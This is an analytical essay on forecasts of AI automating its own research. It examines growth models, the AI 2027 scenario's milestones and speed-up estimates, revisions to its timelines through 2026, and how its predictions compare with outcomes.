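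In the AI models, the corresponding link is E = kA, under which better software leads to more research. This link could break if companies found it more profitable to sell AI than to use it for research, or if governments limited automated research. Either could happen while r was well above 1. Even if a forecast of infinite growth is wrong, the growth before that point can be real. World population more than doubled in the fifty years after the paper appeared, and AI software could double several times before anything stopped its growth, which could matter a great deal.

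Ord also points out that the standard equation assumes each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a developer has to train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. This delay would have to shrink towards zero for progress to reach infinity by a fixed date.

Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay prevents the singularity in their model, but growth can still be very fast. If r is above 1, the total number of doublings eventually multiplies by r during each delay. With r = 1.5 and a three-month delay, software that had doubled 10 times would have doubled about 15 times after three months and more than 22 times after six.

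### From AI research to economic growth

Better software raises economic output only if AI can also do economically useful work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help in the rest of the economy. AI research could accelerate long before most other work because improving an algorithm, unlike managing a hospital, gives quick and measurable feedback. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

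In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone may not transform growth, whereas automating production would. If machines can build and run more machines without people, the economy can grow as fast as it can reinvest its output. Faster research would speed up this growth further.

AI might let output grow without a matching increase in labour, as coal let it grow without a matching increase in land during the Industrial Revolution. If labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, and the economy doubles its machines while its workforce stays the same, output rises by 32 per cent. With a weight of 0.3, output rises by 62 per cent, and with a weight of zero, it doubles. The less production depends on labour, the more each round of investment adds to the output available for the next, even without new inventions.

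AI has not yet reduced labour's role in the economy as much as industrialisation reduced land's. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight fell by almost half in a century, but labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. Labour may also be harder to replace than land was, because coal only had to supply energy, while people do thousands of different tasks at work. Even if a technology can do most of those tasks, the economy may still depend on people for the rest.

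Wages could show whether labour was losing importance, as rents did for land. If wages stayed the same share of rapidly growing income while companies built far more data centres and robots, labour would still be the bottleneck.

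## AI 2027: a forecast built as a sequence of milestones

Most models of automated AI research begin when AI can already do all the research. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the steps before and after that point. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

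The take-off speed in AI 2027 comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a separate forecast published in April 2025. It divides the transition into stages and gives each a definition and a date, much as Rostow had done for economic growth.

### Four milestones

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer and 30 times as fast. With 5 per cent of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers.
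- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further above the company's best researcher than the best is above the median one. The distance is twice as large, measured in ratios. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, this AI is worth nine of the best.
- **Artificial superintelligence** exceeds the best human professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

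Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed the first milestone would arrive in March 2027. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI help or larger training runs, and how much AI would speed up progress in software along the way.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% range | Human-only years to the next | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Mar 2027 (assumed) | – | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 |
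| Superhuman AI researcher | Jul 2027 | Mar 2027 to Mar 2028 | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Nov 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 95 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Apr 2028 | Jun 2027 to after 2100 | – | 2,000 |

Take the first gap. At a constant speed-up of 5, four years of human work would take about ten months, and at 25 it would take about two. The speed-up rises from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, so the answer lies in between. If a gap needs T years of human work, and the speed-up grows from a to b by equal factors over equal shares of that work, the time it takes is

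T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

With T = 4, a = 5 and b = 25, the formula gives a median of 0.40 years, or nearly five months. Including the 15 per cent chance of no gap lowers the median to about four months, as in the table. The same formula gives 0.3 years for the second gap and 0.16 for the third, which match the published medians.

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human work. If the speed-up stayed at 5 times, they would take nearly 24 years, so a take-off of about one year depends on the much larger speed-ups later.

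### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but that people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. To estimate the overall speed-up in AI research, they guessed how much compute abundant coding labour could save in different ways, such as catching bugs before an experiment ran, and multiplied the guesses together. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but they rejected that figure because it felt too high.

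AI 2027 used surveys instead. Making every researcher 30 times faster would speed up progress only about sevenfold, since each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Having 30 times as many workers would multiply that by 3, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. It then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. This gave an overall speedup of 26 times, and a second survey gave 24. Both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

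The figure of 250 has the weakest support. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one. The typical answer was about six times, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. A superintelligent researcher is defined as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so the factor of 3.25 is applied twice. That multiplies the speed-up by about 10, from 25 to 250. The calculation assumes that gains in ability speed up research as much beyond the human range as within it.

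The 19-year estimate is similarly sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that automating a median researcher would take 10 years of research effort and matching the best would take 5 more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. Two more steps that each multiply it by 1.5 would bring the total to 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years, 19 more than the 15 already spent. If matching the best took 10 more years instead of 5, the factor would be 2 and the estimate would rise from 19 years to 60. The second gap would then last about eleven months instead of under four.

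### Does the order have to hold?

The order of the milestones follows largely from their definitions. A superhuman AI researcher can do everything a superhuman coder can, so the coder cannot arrive later, and the other milestones are nested in much the same way. Reaching them in this order will therefore not confirm the theory.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for a gap between the first two milestones. Developers have plenty of code to train on and can test whether a program works, but checking whether somebody chose the right experiment is much harder. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland allow that the two milestones might coincide. They would also coincide if AI mastered research judgement first, because coding would then be the last missing skill.

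Some early evidence supports this possibility. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the forecast, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers, even though AI had not yet fully automated coding. Such tasks may leave out the hardest part of choosing a research direction. But if the result holds more generally, there may be no period in which AI writes the code while people supply the ideas.

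Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that AI may automate most other work before AI research, because research needs such a broad set of abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own research, and that the work is cognitive and produces plenty of data. Rapid progress in coding supports their reply so far. If Erdil and Barnett were right, the four milestones could still arrive in order, but AI would transform the economy before an intelligence explosion instead of after it.

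Progress could also stall. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would require a scientific advance, which might take people 2 to 15 years. Their range for superintelligence leaves at least a 10 per cent chance that it arrives after 2100, even with superhuman coders in 2027. However, they reasoned that most obstacles to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would have blocked the coder too, so the gap between the two is shorter in their forecast than it might be if the coder arrived in another year.

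Kuznets required each stage to have testable features that no other stage shares, and he required a theory of how each stage leads to the next. *AI 2027* explains these transitions better than Rostow does, because in its forecast each kind of AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. The milestones are testable in principle, but only with a company's internal data. The speed-up is harder to measure, because that requires comparing the company with an imaginary version of itself that does not use AI.

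The milestones are least convincing as distinct stages. The first superhuman coder would already have some research judgement, and the two kinds of AI researcher differ only in degree. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research judgement as one skill, so it predicts a date without separating the first two milestones. But METR acknowledges that this model cannot predict the speed of take-off, which could be faster if superhuman judgement made research far more efficient. The distinction between coding and judgement is therefore useful even if the stages have no clear boundary.

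### Objections to the modelling

A common objection is that the tasks AI cannot speed up, known as weak links, hold back the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that AI could make each experiment more valuable. A company that ran no more experiments but learned three times as much from each would progress three times as fast. The reply is sound, but it depends on how much better than people an AI can be at choosing experiments, and the main evidence for that is the survey of eight friends.

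Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* questions the roughly 2,500-fold speed-up at the end of the scenario, when AI makes about a decade of progress every day. It also criticises the scenario for not fully listing the activities that make up AI research. Without such a list, it is hard to check which activities would remain slow.

Researchers also disagree about the returns to research effort, r. In one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's examples, 50 per cent more effort (0.6 doublings) makes research five times as fast (2.3 doublings), which implies an r of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later 1.2, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were all below 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that such estimates mostly measure how efficiently new methods can match old results, and so miss abilities that the old methods could never have reached. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that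 the transformer's advantage grows with scale lends some support to this argument, but nobody has shown that the correction is large enough to raise r to 4.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also acknowledged that they did not model uncertainty about the speed-ups, so their ranges are probably too narrow, and that they left out growth in compute, which would make take-off faster. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

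### Later dates, then earlier ones

Lifland lengthened the companion forecast for the first milestone within weeks, in May 2025, after feedback, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). At the end of the year, the group behind the scenario replaced both forecasts with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

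The critic Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario a work of fiction, took the later dates as proof that its analysis had never been sound in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. This was premature, since the authors had always thought later dates possible, and in 2026 their forecasts became earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This new milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

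By August the group had a more direct method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, it would arrive in late 2027.

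The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also began to allow for the time each new model takes to train, which made the forecast take-off somewhat slower. Its dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, but it will make the dates harder to check if companies or governments slow development down.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the dates again, forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

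The main reason for the change was the roughly twofold acceleration reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4 per cent.

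A surprise of that size means the model or the measurement was wrong, or something unlikely happened. Lifland and colleagues considered several possible faults in the model without reaching firm conclusions. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That date deserves little confidence because it comes from the extreme end of the simulations, produced by a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, rely less on the model but still depend on a recent burst of progress continuing.

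### The record by late 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. The table compares some of the predictions with what happened.

| Measure | Scenario or its model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
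| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | yes | no sign of it |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | about 3 working weeks | under 27 hours for public models in November |

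The last outcome follows from METR's time horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success. The horizon at 80 per cent must be shorter, and three working weeks are 120 hours, more than four times as long as even the 27 hours. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the public models were still at least seven months behind, though companies' unreleased models may be closer.

These grades depend on how the graders combine the measures. Seven of the fifteen predictions for 2025 concerned compute, and counting each prediction equally raised the average pace to 75 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average across categories, which gave a lower score. They also disclosed that their original graph of time horizons was incorrect. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but slightly ahead of a central run of the model behind it.

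Most of the successful predictions support the trend, but not the claim that AI speeds up its own development. Revenue, investment and test scores could all have grown as they did even if AI had contributed nothing to that development. It may have contributed very little in 2025, since AI's help with research was well behind the scenario's schedule, while most other measures were closer to it. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025.

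METR's assessment of Anthropic tries to separate AI's contribution from other causes. According to The Indian Express, staff using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while models improved only about twice as fast. Such self-reports are probably too high, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expected this kind of gap when they estimated that a hundredfold gain in coding speed would produce a fivefold gain in research.

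It is less clear whether the scenario is ahead of schedule. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of schedule. That figure is for overall progress, which includes the effect of larger training runs, whereas the scenario had AI making software progress alone 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of ordinary progress, as the original forecast assumed, it would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If it accounts for four-fifths, it would have to improve about 1.9 times as fast, which is on schedule.

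The estimate of AI's effect is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and found a factor of only 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so it does not contradict Naam's finding that AI improved much more slowly at real work inside OpenAI.

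If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research, as the first part of the causal story requires. The scenario places the first superhuman coder in March 2027, so the gaps between milestones cannot yet be measured, and the 25-fold and 250-fold speed-ups remain untested.
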